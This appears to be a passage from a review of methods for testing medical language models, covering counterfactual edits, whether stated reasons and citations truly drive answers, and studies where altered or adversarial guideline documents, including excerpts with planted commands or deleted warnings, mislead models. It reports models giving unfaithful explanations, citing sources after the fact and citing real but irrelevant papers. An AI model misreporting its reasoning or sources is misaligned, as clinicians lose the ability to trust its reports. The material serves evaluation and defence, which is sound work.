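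Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3 percent) succeeded. MedGemma succeeded in 63.3 percent of its attempts and answered 87.1 percent of the original questions correctly. A DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters was almost as accurate, at 81.6 percent, but succeeded in only 10.0 percent of its attempts. Evidently, a model that answers a case correctly cannot always identify what would change the answer.

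The low success rate partly reflects how the target answers were chosen, which ignored their distance from the original answer. Another option in the heparin question, 30 units, would be right only for a patient who weighed one kilogram. A doctor asking about a real suggestion would usually choose a plausible alternative. The judging was also weak, because language models rated every edit for plausibility, no clinician checked them, and GPT-4o mini, one of the six models under test, gave 837 of the 900 ratings. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so chance could have produced some of the changes in their answers and hidden others.

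### Do a model's stated reasons decide who can join a trial?

A clinical trial has written entry criteria, and a patient who is turned away may want to know what would have to change to qualify. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested whether the reasons that language models gave for rejecting patients when matching them to trials determined the models' decisions. One language model edited the patient's record so that the stated reasons no longer applied, and another discarded edits that it classified as invalid. The matching system then assessed the edited record. Every system in the table ran on GPT-4.1, except for one run with GPT-5.

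| Matching system | Rejections that became acceptances |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 65.0% |
| TrialGPT | 61.1% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, run on GPT-5 | 59.5% |
| LLMMatch, asked to list the changes needed | 57.7% |
| LLMMatch | 48.9% |
| ZSPM | 26.6% |

Even the best system rejected more than a third of the patients after edits removed its reasons for rejecting them. Invalid edits may explain some of these rejections, since a clinician who checked a sample of the edits found only about 80 percent valid. But they cannot explain all of them. If 80 percent of the edits were valid for every system and no invalid edit led to an acceptance, the best system would have reversed about 81 percent of its decisions after valid edits, and ZSPM about 33 percent.

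A stated reason can also be true even when correcting it doesn't reverse the suggestion. A trial accepts only patients who meet all its criteria. If a patient has both the wrong stage of cancer and poor kidney function, a system that mentions only the cancer stage has given a true reason, but changing the stage will not make the patient eligible. This may be why LLMMatch did better when its prompt explicitly asked for every change needed. However, an incomplete list is nearly as misleading as a false one for a patient deciding what to do next.

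The paper's own system, VERDICT, gets its reasons from a solver, a program that checks whether a set of conditions can all hold at once, rather than from a language model. Language models translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logical conditions, each marked as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved. The solver then makes the decision. For a rejected patient, it also calculates the smallest set of conditions that would have to change. Changing them must reverse the decision, because the solver uses the same logic to make the decision and to find the changes.

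That guarantee covers the logical conditions, not the original text. If the language model misreads a kidney test, the solver will reason correctly from the wrong number. With GPT-5 mini as the language model, VERDICT's eligibility judgments differed from the benchmark's on 59 of 363 patient-trial pairs. The researchers traced 10 of these to mistakes in translating the text and 31 to different assumptions about missing information. The records were synthetic, and real charts contain more gaps and contradictions. The approach suits trial criteria because they are already written as rules. A solver could handle the narrow rule that an allergy excludes penicillins, but most treatment decisions also involve judgments that no complete set of rules covers.

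### Can a reader predict the next answer?

Many explanations give a reason for a suggestion without naming a change to the case that would alter it. For example, the explanation for suggesting doxycycline may be only that the patient has a penicillin allergy. A reader will infer that the model would suggest a different drug for a patient without the allergy, and rerunning the case with the allergy removed can show whether that inference is right. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answer to a changed case.

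*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a model that answers that dolphins swim and explains that all aquatic animals do. A reader would then expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though both answers are true.

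Nobody can predict the exact wording of free text, so Limpijankit and colleagues broke explanations into separate points. They took health questions from a Taiwanese website and had GPT-4 Turbo give advice with an explanation. The model also wrote new questions meant to share the patient details the explanation relied on. Three students then checked how much of the advice in the explanation reappeared in the model's answers to the new questions. This share, called precision in the paper, was 0.51 when the model explained itself before giving its advice and 0.59 when it did so afterwards. For summaries of news articles, the figures were 0.81 and 0.89.

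The medical figures come from a small sample and an imperfect procedure. Only 52 of the 90 new medical questions contained all the patient details needed for a prediction, and GPT-4 Turbo split the medical explanations into points correctly only 57 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for news. A changed answer can also be medically appropriate. In the paper's example, someone with chest pain during exercise then mentions a new supplement high in caffeine. The model should now advise stopping the supplement, which a reader of the first explanation could not have predicted.

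A rerun also needs a new session. When the researchers left the original explanation in the prompt in one of their checks, precision rose to 1.00. A doctor who asks a follow-up question in the same conversation may therefore see the explanation and answer agree perfectly, but that agreement would disappear with the next patient.

Precision alone does not reveal how much the explanation helped, because a reader might have predicted the answer just as well without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures the difference:

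simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If readers predict 70 of 100 answers correctly from the case and the original answer alone, and 80 when they also see the explanation, the gain is 10 percentage points. In that study the readers are other language models, and the study concludes in its subtitle that self-explanations "help predict model behavior". *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same comparison, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies it to human users as well as language models. The failures described above can still occur when the gain is positive, because explanations can improve predictions on average and still be wrong about an individual patient. In this example, readers who see the explanation would still mispredict one answer in five.

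### Using a stated condition

A doctor can safely use the model's reply as a reminder of what to check. When the model replies that it would suggest amoxicillin if the patient had no penicillin allergy, the doctor can ask her what happened when she last took penicillin. The question is worth asking whether or not the allergy actually led to the model's suggestion, because the answer comes from the patient.

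For a reviewer who wants to explain the model's behavior, the same reply is only a hypothesis. To test it, the reviewer changes the allergy everywhere in the chart, as any valid clinical edit requires. The reviewer then runs the original, the edited version and a version with a benign edit several times each in new sessions. If the reply names a threshold, such as a kidney test result below which the dose would change, the reviewer should try values on both sides of it, because a single extreme value could confirm the reply without showing where the real threshold is.

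If the answer changes as predicted, the reviewer knows that this change is enough to alter this suggestion. Other changes might do the same, including ones the model never mentioned. A model whose suggestions depend on insurance status may not list it among its reasons, so the reviewer should also edit a few facts that ought to be irrelevant. The two routes work well together because the model's reply can shorten the list of facts to remove. With four candidate facts, the reviewer can test all 16 combinations.

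If the model still suggests doxycycline after the reviewer removes every mention of the allergy and the chart states that the patient has no known drug allergies, the reviewer should reject the stated reason, at least as a complete explanation. The reviewer might next vary the guideline page in the prompt, since the model could be following or ignoring it.

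## What happens when the supplied evidence says something different?

When a reviewer changes the guideline page in the pneumonia patient's prompt, how the model should respond depends on whether the new page is trustworthy. Hospitals supply guidelines because medical advice keeps changing after a model's training ends. If a new edition shortens the course of antibiotics, a model that still suggests the length from its training defeats the purpose of supplying the page. But a page can be out of date, corrupted or deliberately altered, and a model that follows it regardless will pass the error on to the doctor.

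A model should neither always follow a supplied document nor always ignore it. Detecting both failures requires false documents and genuine updates, just as a tester needs both invariance and responsiveness tests. The studies below mostly used false documents, so they measure how well models resist errors much better than how readily they update.

To judge whether to trust a page, a model can do little more than compare it with parametric knowledge, the patient's notes and any other documents in the prompt, and look for a date and a publisher. A conflict with parametric knowledge is ambiguous because it could come from an error in the page or a genuine change in practice. The size of the discrepancy helps a little, since ten times the usual dose is much less believable than three days of antibiotics instead of five.

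### Trials of treatments that make no sense

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested an extreme form of the problem with a dataset called MedCounterFact. They started from 203 questions already answered in reviews by Cochrane, an organization that collects and weighs medical trials. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. Each comes with the trial reports behind the review's answer, about two on average.

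GPT-5-mini then replaced the treatment everywhere in the question and the trials, leaving the rest of the text alone. Each question received four replacements:

- a made-up word, such as "blirbex"
- a real medical treatment, usually for a different condition, such as insulin
- an everyday object, such as a bowling ball
- a toxic or illegal substance, such as mustard gas or heroin

For substances known to be deadly in overdose, the researchers added the words "toxic dose". GPT-5-mini refused to write three of the toxic versions, which left 809 altered items.

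Nine models answered each item under four prompts. One contained only the question, and the other three added the trials. One of those three also told the model to be skeptical, and another gave it the role of an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer. The models chose among "higher", "lower", "no difference" and "uncertain", or wrote free text that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted into the same four categories.

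Without the trials, the models were more often uncertain about the altered treatments. With the trials in the prompt, they largely gave the same answers as they had for the real treatments, and the clinician role made no difference. The skeptical prompt produced more "uncertain" answers, but even then, replacing the real treatment raised their share by less than 13 percentage points on average for every model. Size, medical training and step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help.

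The models responded to poisons and household objects much as they did to nonsense words. Once the trials were in the prompt, the models rarely wrote in their reasoning that the treatment was implausible, and up to 80 percent of outputs about toxic substances showed no hesitation. Sometimes they explained the problem away, as in one response suggesting that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material.

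A case study of the word "toaster" in Qwen2.5-7B suggests how this happens. Mo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numerical representations to distinguish treatments from objects. After the word had appeared about six times in the altered trials, the classifier consistently labeled it a treatment. It did not do so when the word appeared in randomly chosen sentences from other trials, so medical context alone was not enough. The case study covers only one word in one small model.

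Mo and colleagues also tried two remedies on two small models. In one, a separate model flagged implausible or dangerous evidence. In the other, the model answered from its own knowledge before seeing the trials, then was shown that answer alongside them. Both remedies slightly increased the models' uncertainty, but the models still tended to follow the trials, even when the prompt identified the anomaly.

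### Why evidence adherence is not a score of quality

The study's "evidence adherence rate" is the share of responses that match the Cochrane review's answer for the original treatment. Whether a high rate is good depends on the replacement. "Blirbex" could be the name of a new drug, and a model that has never encountered it should rely on the trials. If the replacement is mustard gas, adherence means the model has treated a poison as a valid therapy. Averaging the rates for these two kinds of replacement would produce a number with no clear meaning.

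Adherence is also a weak sign that a model has understood the trials. The correct answer to 46.3 percent of the questions is "no difference", so a program that always gave that answer would get that score without reading anything. In runs where the software did not have to split up the evidence, adherence was between 40 and 60 percent.

The wording of the questions makes some of the behavior less surprising. The questions were about what "these studies" show, so a model that answers "higher" for a bowling ball may be reporting the text accurately. The prompts defined "uncertain" in terms of imprecise or missing evidence, and only the skeptical prompt instructed models to prefer it when evidence looked implausible. The best answer would give the trials' reported result and warn that it cannot be right, but none of the four labels can express that. The lack of warnings in the models' reasoning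 and the small effect of the skeptical prompt are stronger evidence of a fault than the answers alone.

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and several have only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their developers have since released newer systems, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

### Plausible but wrong health advice

A persuasive page that recommends a useless remedy is a more realistic danger than an absurd clinical trial. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 22 questions about COVID-19 and 27 about general health, such as whether duct tape treats warts. Human assessors had already labeled real web documents as helpful or harmful for each question. The researchers added six types of adversarial document, generated by other software to look credible while supporting the wrong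 answer.

The table shows how often two of the models gave the answer that matches accepted medical evidence when the question was neutrally worded and came with one document or none.

| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1, general health | GPT-5, general health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-5, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |
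| Harmful, from the web | 37.7% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 80.2% |
| Helpful document with its facts inverted | 34.5% | 37.1% | 78.8% | 82.9% |
| Written from scratch to support the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 31.1% |

The differences are too large for chance to explain, but the individual figures are less precise than the paper's confidence intervals indicate, because the intervals treat every document as a separate observation although several documents belong to the same question. The researchers suggest that the models resisted COVID-19 misinformation better because developers had trained them more carefully on that subject. However, the COVID-19 documents also came from news sites, while the other set came from the general web.

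Adding a helpful document reduced the damage done by a misleading one but did not eliminate it. In one general-health test, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7 percent of the time when it saw only a document written to support the wrong answer. With a helpful document as well, it was right 39.1 percent of the time if the helpful document came first and 45.0 percent if it came second. When eight of ten passages were helpful, accuracy often reached 100 percent.

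An ordinary ranking program selected a much worse mix of passages. More than nine of the ten were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0 percent of the neutrally worded general-health questions correctly. The 13.0 percent figure is not an estimate of accuracy in a hospital, because more than three quarters of the documents in the collection were adversarial even before ranking.

The wording of the question also affected accuracy. Amirshahi and colleagues wrote versions of questions that leaned towards or away from the right answer. For a question about whether the drug Dupixent treats eczema, which it does, one version mentioned that a doctor had recommended it and another expressed disbelief. Without documents, GPT-4.1 answered 92.5 percent of general-health questions correctly when the wording leaned towards the right answer and 66.7 percent when it leaned away. A helpful document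 raised these figures to 97.4 and 93.0 percent, narrowing the gap.

The paper reports that this order held across models and datasets, but its results contain exceptions. Given a helpful document about COVID-19, GPT-5 was right 86.0 percent of the time when the wording favored the right answer and 95.8 percent when it favored the wrong one. Claude 3.5 Haiku also did better in several tests when the wording favored the wrong answer. A tester who swaps guideline pages should keep the doctor's question identical, because it is hard to predict whether a change in wording will raise or lower accuracy.

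### Did the document replace a correct answer?

A wrong answer given after a false document does not prove that the document caused it, since the model might have been wrong anyway. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, dealt with this by asking each question without documents first. They then edited one statement in a supporting passage so that it favored a particular wrong answer. Their main measure counts only the questions that the model had originally answered correctly:

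misleading rate = (questions answered correctly without documents, where the model then gives the planted wrong answer) / (questions answered correctly without documents)

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly without documents. When given the edited documents, it gives the planted answer to 40 questions, including 25 it had first answered correctly. The misleading rate is 25 out of 60, or about 42 percent. The model had already answered the other 15 incorrectly, and may have given the planted answer to some of them before it saw the document. Overall accuracy would count these 15 errors together with the 25 answers that changed from correct to wrong.

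Zhou and colleagues tested fifteen systems on material that included 1,000 English questions from MedQA. A strict instruction made the documents the primary source of truth, even if they appeared mistaken, while a soft one let the model prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

| System | Correct without documents, of 1,000 | Misleading rate, strict instruction | Misleading rate, soft instruction |
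|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 912 | 21.4% | 9.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 905 | 18.7% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 889 | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 583 | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Search-R1, trained to use a search engine | 597 | 52.6% | 43.8% |

The strict instruction raised the misleading rate in all fifteen systems, and did so again on 1,000 Chinese medical questions. This is partly because the instruction told the models to follow documents that looked wrong. But even when allowed to disagree, GPT-5.6 abandoned nearly one in ten of its correct answers. The problem therefore persists in newer models than those in MedCounterFact.

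A model that answers correctly without documents may have guessed. If every question had four options and Llama 3 8B guessed at random whenever it did not know, about 24 percent of its correct answers would be guesses. For GPT-5.6, the figure would be about 3 percent. A document can easily change a guessed answer, so some of the gap between the two models may reflect how much they knew rather than how well they resisted contradictory documents. Asking each question several times without documents would identify many of these guesses.

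The soft instruction looks safer, but it may make a model less willing to accept a correct document. With unedited passages, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2 percent under the strict instruction and 88.7 percent under the soft one. The average loss among the seven models the researchers accessed through online services was only about two points. These accuracy figures call for caution because DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse with correct passages than with none, and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the figures.

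Zhou and colleagues examined this trade-off more closely in a separate experiment on 500 trivia questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. The strict instruction to trust documents raised the misleading rate from 50.5 to 64.5 percent for Llama 3 8B and from 54.2 to 63.8 percent for Qwen3 8B. It had no detectable benefit on the questions the models had originally answered wrongly, where correct documents led them to the right answer in about 70 to 73 percent of cases under either instruction.

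That result may not apply to a revised clinical guideline. In the experiment, the correct documents supplied trivia answers that a model had missed, while a revised guideline contradicts advice that may have been correct when the model was trained. An instruction to prefer well-known facts could then make the model keep the old advice. A test would need real revisions published after the model's training ended.

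### Choosing between an authentic and an altered guideline

Clinical software may also have to decide which of two conflicting pages to use. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 invented hospital cases that a physician had reviewed. Each case came with an authentic guideline excerpt and a copy with one alteration, in random order. Asked to pick the more trustworthy excerpt, the models picked the altered one in 40.6 percent of 10,500 decisions, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice.

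| Alteration | Altered excerpt chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information deleted | 54.9% |
| Reason not to give a drug removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Wrong group of patients | 49.9% |
| False sign of authority added | 47.4% |
| Recommendation reversed | 44.2% |
| Command to prefer this excerpt added | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an outdated version | 11.9% |

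The models were best at detecting an explicit label and worst at detecting missing safety information. A deletion is hard to detect because the remaining text may all be true. The models had both the complete and shortened excerpts to compare, but described them as equivalent in 67.2 percent of the wrong choices.

The percentages for each type are less certain than the general pattern. Their denominators add up to 12,002 decisions, although the study reports only 10,500, and they imply an overall failure rate of about 47 percent instead of 40.6. The preprint does not explain either discrepancy, so the small differences between neighboring rows may not be reliable.

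The order of the excerpts had a larger effect than their content. The models chose the authentic excerpt about 82 percent of the time when it came first and 37 percent when it came second, a drop of 45 percentage points. Altering the first excerpt lowered its chance of selection by 19 points, from 82 to 63 percent. A probe that always puts the authentic excerpt first would therefore make a model look much better at telling authentic excerpts from altered ones than it is.

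The test measured which source the models chose, so it doesn't show which treatment they would have suggested. A model might pick the excerpt without the allergy warning and still avoid penicillin because the patient's notes mention the allergy. The models also could not reject both excerpts or ask for help. In a hospital, software could compare a page with the publisher's copy before the model sees it, which would catch deletions that the model cannot detect.

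### What to expect in the pneumonia case

For the woman with a penicillin allergy, a reviewer can write down the expected response to each replacement page before running the model.

| Page in the prompt | Expected suggestion | Result to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier NICE edition, with its date | Doxycycline at the same dose, ideally with a note that the page is old | A different drug or dose |
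| Newer American guidance | Three or four days of treatment if she is stable by then, or a reasoned objection | Five days, with no mention of the new advice |
| NICE page with the allergy alternatives deleted | Still no penicillin, because her notes list the allergy | Amoxicillin |
| NICE page altered to recommend amoxicillin despite a penicillin allergy | Doxycycline, with a warning about the page | Amoxicillin, or doxycycline with no warning |
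| NICE page with ten times the usual dose | The usual dose, with a warning about the page | The altered dose |
| NICE page with a five-day course changed to six | Probably six days | None, since the change is believable |

In the last row, following the altered page is a reasonable response to the information available, even though the page is wrong. The fault lies in the hospital's control of its documents. Similarly, in the row for the earlier edition, a model that receives only an old page with no date may have no way to recognize its age. The models in the study by Omar and colleagues usually rejected an excerpt marked as outdated, but they had the current version beside it.

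The reviewer should first run the case several times with no guideline. If the model suggests doxycycline for five days in those runs, a switch to amoxicillin after the altered page is supplied shows that the page changed a sound suggestion. If the model suggests amoxicillin without any page, the same result is much weaker evidence of the page's influence. For the remaining runs, the reviewer should apply the usual controls by keeping the page in the same position each time and using a lightly reworded copy of the original NICE page as the benign edit.

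The results need to be interpreted together. Suppose the model suggests five days of doxycycline whichever page it receives. It passes the tests with the old and altered pages, but it doesn't respond to the American update, which suggests that it may be ignoring all the pages. If it shortens the course for the update but also suggests amoxicillin after the altered page, it may be following any page it receives. A model that shortens the course and rejects the amoxicillin advice does what the doctor needs in both cases. Even if that model's answer cites the page, establishing citation faithfulness requires a test that removes the cited document.

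## Did the cited source shape the answer?

Suppose the model suggests doxycycline for the pneumonia patient and cites the NICE page in its prompt. The citation is correct, since the page lists doxycycline for people with a penicillin allergy. But many older texts give the same advice, so the model may have answered from what it learned in training and then cited the page because the page happened to agree.

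The difference does not harm this patient. It will matter when NICE changes its advice, because a model that answers from memory could keep suggesting the old treatment while citing the new edition. Until then, a hospital that checked only whether citations were correct would not detect the problem.

### Citations added afterwards

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this behavior post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Every faithful citation is therefore correct, but a citation can be correct even if the document had no effect on the statement.

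The researchers looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered general-knowledge questions, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document, where the phrase stated no fact. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document.

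| Document that received the phrase | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

Command R+ cited up to 57 percent of the planted documents. The paper's abstract describes this figure as the share of citations that are unfaithful, but it does not estimate how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The original source also stayed in the prompt, so the model may have taken its answer from there and cited the planted document as well. The experiment shows that Command R+ often cites a document because the words match, but it does not show where the answer came from.

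van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined the internal workings of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it simple questions, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated one. They then copied some of the model's internal values from one run into the other, and measured how this changed its preference for opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence.

One question was about the capital of Uganda, which the document identified as Kampala. Changing the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question was identical in both runs. The model seems to detect that the same name appears in the document and the question, and this influences whether it cites. The values at the answer were not among the strongest influences. Citing was also partly separable from answering. When the researchers amplified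 the components that promote citations, the model added over 90 percent of the citations it had missed, and its answers stayed almost as accurate.

These results make post-rationalization plausible but do not show that it happened, because van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers. Matching names would also have worked well in this test, because the unrelated documents were randomly chosen facts that would rarely mention Uganda. A document about Uganda that omitted the capital would better test whether the model checks more than the name.

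### The removal test

A reviewer who cannot see inside a model can still remove the source and rerun the case. Suppose the pneumonia prompt contains the NICE page and a hospital leaflet on antibiotics, and the model recommends five days of treatment, citing NICE. The reviewer chooses that one claim and runs four versions of the prompt, several times each:

1. Keep both sources, and note how often the claim appears and what the model cites for it.
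2. Remove the NICE page, including its title, and keep the leaflet.
3. Put an irrelevant page of similar length, such as guidance on eczema, in the NICE page's place.
4. Remove all the sources, leaving only the patient's notes and the question.

The irrelevant page helps separate the effect of the NICE page's content from the effect of including any page. The version without sources shows what the model suggests from what it learned in training. In the table, "changes" means a change beyond the instability floor.

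| NICE page removed | Irrelevant page instead | No sources | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The content of the NICE page influenced the claim |
| Same | Same | Changes | The leaflet is enough to produce the claim |
| Same | Same | Same | The model can make the claim without any source, and may or may not have used the page |
| Changes | Changes | Same | The leaflet points to a different answer, and the NICE page outweighed it |
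| Changes | Same | Changes | The presence of a second page mattered, but its content did not |
| Same | Changes | Same | The irrelevant page distracted the model |

If removing the cited page leaves the answer unchanged, the page may still have contributed to the original answer. The test shows only whether the model would have made the claim without the page. When the page and the model's memory are each enough to produce the claim, removing the page changes nothing, just as deleting one of two allergy entries changed nothing. If a second document repeats the fact, the reviewer can remove both documents, but can't remove the model's memory in the same way.

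The best way to check whether a page shaped the answer is to test a claim on which the page and the model's memory differ, such as a NICE page altered to recommend a six-day course. If the model gives five days without sources but six with that page, the page supplied the number. Token probabilities, where available, can also show that a page partly influenced the model without changing the drug it suggested.

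An answer that changes when the cited page is removed can also mislead the reviewer. Many clinical systems instruct the model to answer only from the supplied documents, so it may decline to name a drug without the page, even if it could have named the right one. The reviewer should count these refusals separately from other changed answers.

### Removing evidence from a medical search agent

In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) used removal to compare ways of training a model that searches medical guidelines, databases and research abstracts before answering. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version learned only from worked examples. Two others learned from worked examples and then had reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

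For the outcome-trained version, the score depended on reaching the correct answer, regardless of whether the evidence supported the explanation. The faithfulness-trained version used a stricter formula:

score = A × G + 0.2V + 0.5F − 0.1N

A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. G is 1 if a separate language model judges that every claim in the explanation cites a retrieved passage that supports it, and 0 if any claim fails this test. V is the share of searches that found relevant material. F is the average strength of support, or −0.5 if any claim fails. N is the number of searches as a share of the maximum. A correct answer with one unsupported claim therefore gets no credit for being correct.

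Outcome training raised accuracy by about five points over worked examples alone, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5 to 31.8 percent. With faithfulness training, it was 4.7 percent. In one case, both trained versions correctly suggested metformin with empagliflozin for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a previous heart attack. The outcome-trained version added, without retrieving the trial, that empagliflozin had reduced major cardiovascular events by 38 percent. In the trial, the drug reduced those events by 14 percent and cardiovascular deaths by 38 percent. A doctor who checked only the recommended drugs would have missed the error.

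The researchers then ran an ablation on 800 questions. They replaced everything the model retrieved with passages for other questions, or with a line stating that the search had found nothing relevant.

| Training | Accuracy with normal evidence | With irrelevant evidence | With no evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.64% | 61.25% | 57.88% |
| Outcome-trained | 74.56% | 69.38% | 67.75% |
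| Faithfulness-trained | 75.12% | 58.50% | 54.63% |

Irrelevant evidence lowered the outcome-trained model's score by 5.18 points and the faithfulness-trained model's by 16.62. This suggests that the faithfulness-trained model's answers depend much more on what it retrieves.

The exact drops are doubtful because the scores with normal evidence are identical to the paper's averages over its full benchmarks, which contain thousands of questions. Accuracy on 800 questions must be a multiple of 0.125 points, which is true of the scores with irrelevant or missing evidence but not of those with normal evidence. Comparing models given the same kind of evidence avoids the problem. With irrelevant evidence, the faithfulness-trained model scored almost 11 points lower than the outcome-trained one, although the two were about equally accurate with normal evidence.

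The ablation measures average accuracy, so it does not prove that any particular citation was faithful. Every version answered more than half the questions correctly without evidence, and on those questions removing the source would often leave the answer unchanged, which is an ambiguous result. The faithfulness-trained model may also have learned to withhold answers it could have given from memory, which would lower its score without evidence. Chen and colleagues state that their method measures whether evidence supports a claim, not whether it influenced the decision. Greater dependence on evidence also has a drawback, since the faithfulness-trained model did worst when the search failed.

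### Clues in titles and identifiers

A removal test can fail if the tester deletes a document's text but leaves its name. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, 2026) measured how much a name can reveal. Three models classified 250 published cancer trials by whether each had met its main goal. They saw the title and abstract, the title alone, or only the DOI, an article's permanent identifier. In two further versions, they saw an abstract that reported the opposite result, with or without the original DOI.

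| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Title only | 82% | 88% | 79% |
| DOI only | 67% | 63% | 63% |
| Reversed result | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| Reversed result with original DOI | 99% | 97% | 95% |

For the reversed abstracts, an answer is correct if it matches the new result. Few titles revealed the result, since the researchers had to edit only 13 of the 250 titles when they reversed the results. Yet the models correctly classified about four in five trials or more from the title alone. Some of this accuracy may come from memory of well-known trials, and some from hints such as the type of treatment.

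The DOI gave the models some information about whether a trial was positive. GPT-5.2 answered "positive" for 76 percent of the positive trials and 45 percent of the negative ones, and the gaps for the other two models were almost as wide. A model with no information would answer "positive" equally often for both groups. The results can still look weak, because a program that always answered "positive" would score 58.4 percent. The models may have memorized the trial, but they may also have used the journal and year, which a DOI can reveal. Windisch proposes swapping DOIs between trials to separate these explanations.

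When the abstract stated a result outright, the models almost always followed it over the DOI. Adding the original DOI lowered accuracy by about one point for Gemini and Claude, which could be chance because the study reports no repeated runs. A clinical guideline seldom settles a patient's treatment in a single explicit sentence, so a familiar title might have more influence on the answer. In the pneumonia case, the reviewer should delete NICE's name and the page title along with the text, then run another version with only the title restored.

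### Real papers on the wrong subject

Models sometimes cite documents they never received. These citations cannot be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, and many are also incorrect. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) tested models on 36 scenarios about rare nerve and muscle diseases. When four models were not asked for citations, none gave the number of a relevant paper in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The researchers then told three models to cite a PubMed number for every clinical claim.

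| Model | Different numbers cited | Paper in the right disease field | Paper in another field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

More than 90 percent of the numbers led to a real paper, so a doctor who checked only that the paper existed would usually be reassured. Even the 15.3 percent figure probably overstates how many citations were correct, because a paper counted as relevant if it dealt with neuromuscular disease, whether or not it supported the claim.

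Language models were poor at noticing the problem. When three of them rated how verifiable the answers were, they gave those written without sources an average of 4.34 out of 5. After the models received a report on which papers existed and what those papers covered, the average fell to 1.38. The first ratings evidently reflected how well referenced the text looked.

Ahmed and colleagues also built a system that writes answers from a database in which every fact has a PubMed number. All the papers it cited were in the right field. In their abstract, they report 99 percent agreement between claims and sources in a sample of 200, but they counted a claim as agreeing whenever the source did not contradict it. Only 53 percent followed directly from the cited paper's abstract. The check did not include the full text, which may have supported some of the rest.

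### Quotations that a reader can check

A verbatim quotation is easier to check than a reference to a whole paper, because software can confirm that the words appear in the source and the doctor can compare them with the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. The prompt told each model to follow every clinical claim with an exact quote from the guideline sections it had received. A language model judged whether the quotes supported the whole claim, and its judgments agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 70 cases. The table shows six of the models.

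| Model | Claims with a verbatim quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Fully supported after a search for missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most failures were details the quote didn't cover. Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week to reduce her risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quote gave the dose and the purpose but not the week. Longer sentences failed more often, but Claude Opus 5 also did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of similar length. Telling the models to quote support for every point helped most of them but didn't close the gap.

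For the last column, a language model searched the sections the answering model had received for the missing evidence. It usually found the evidence, so better quoting would make many more claims checkable. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, a fully supported claim can still be wrong for the patient if the guideline is out of date.

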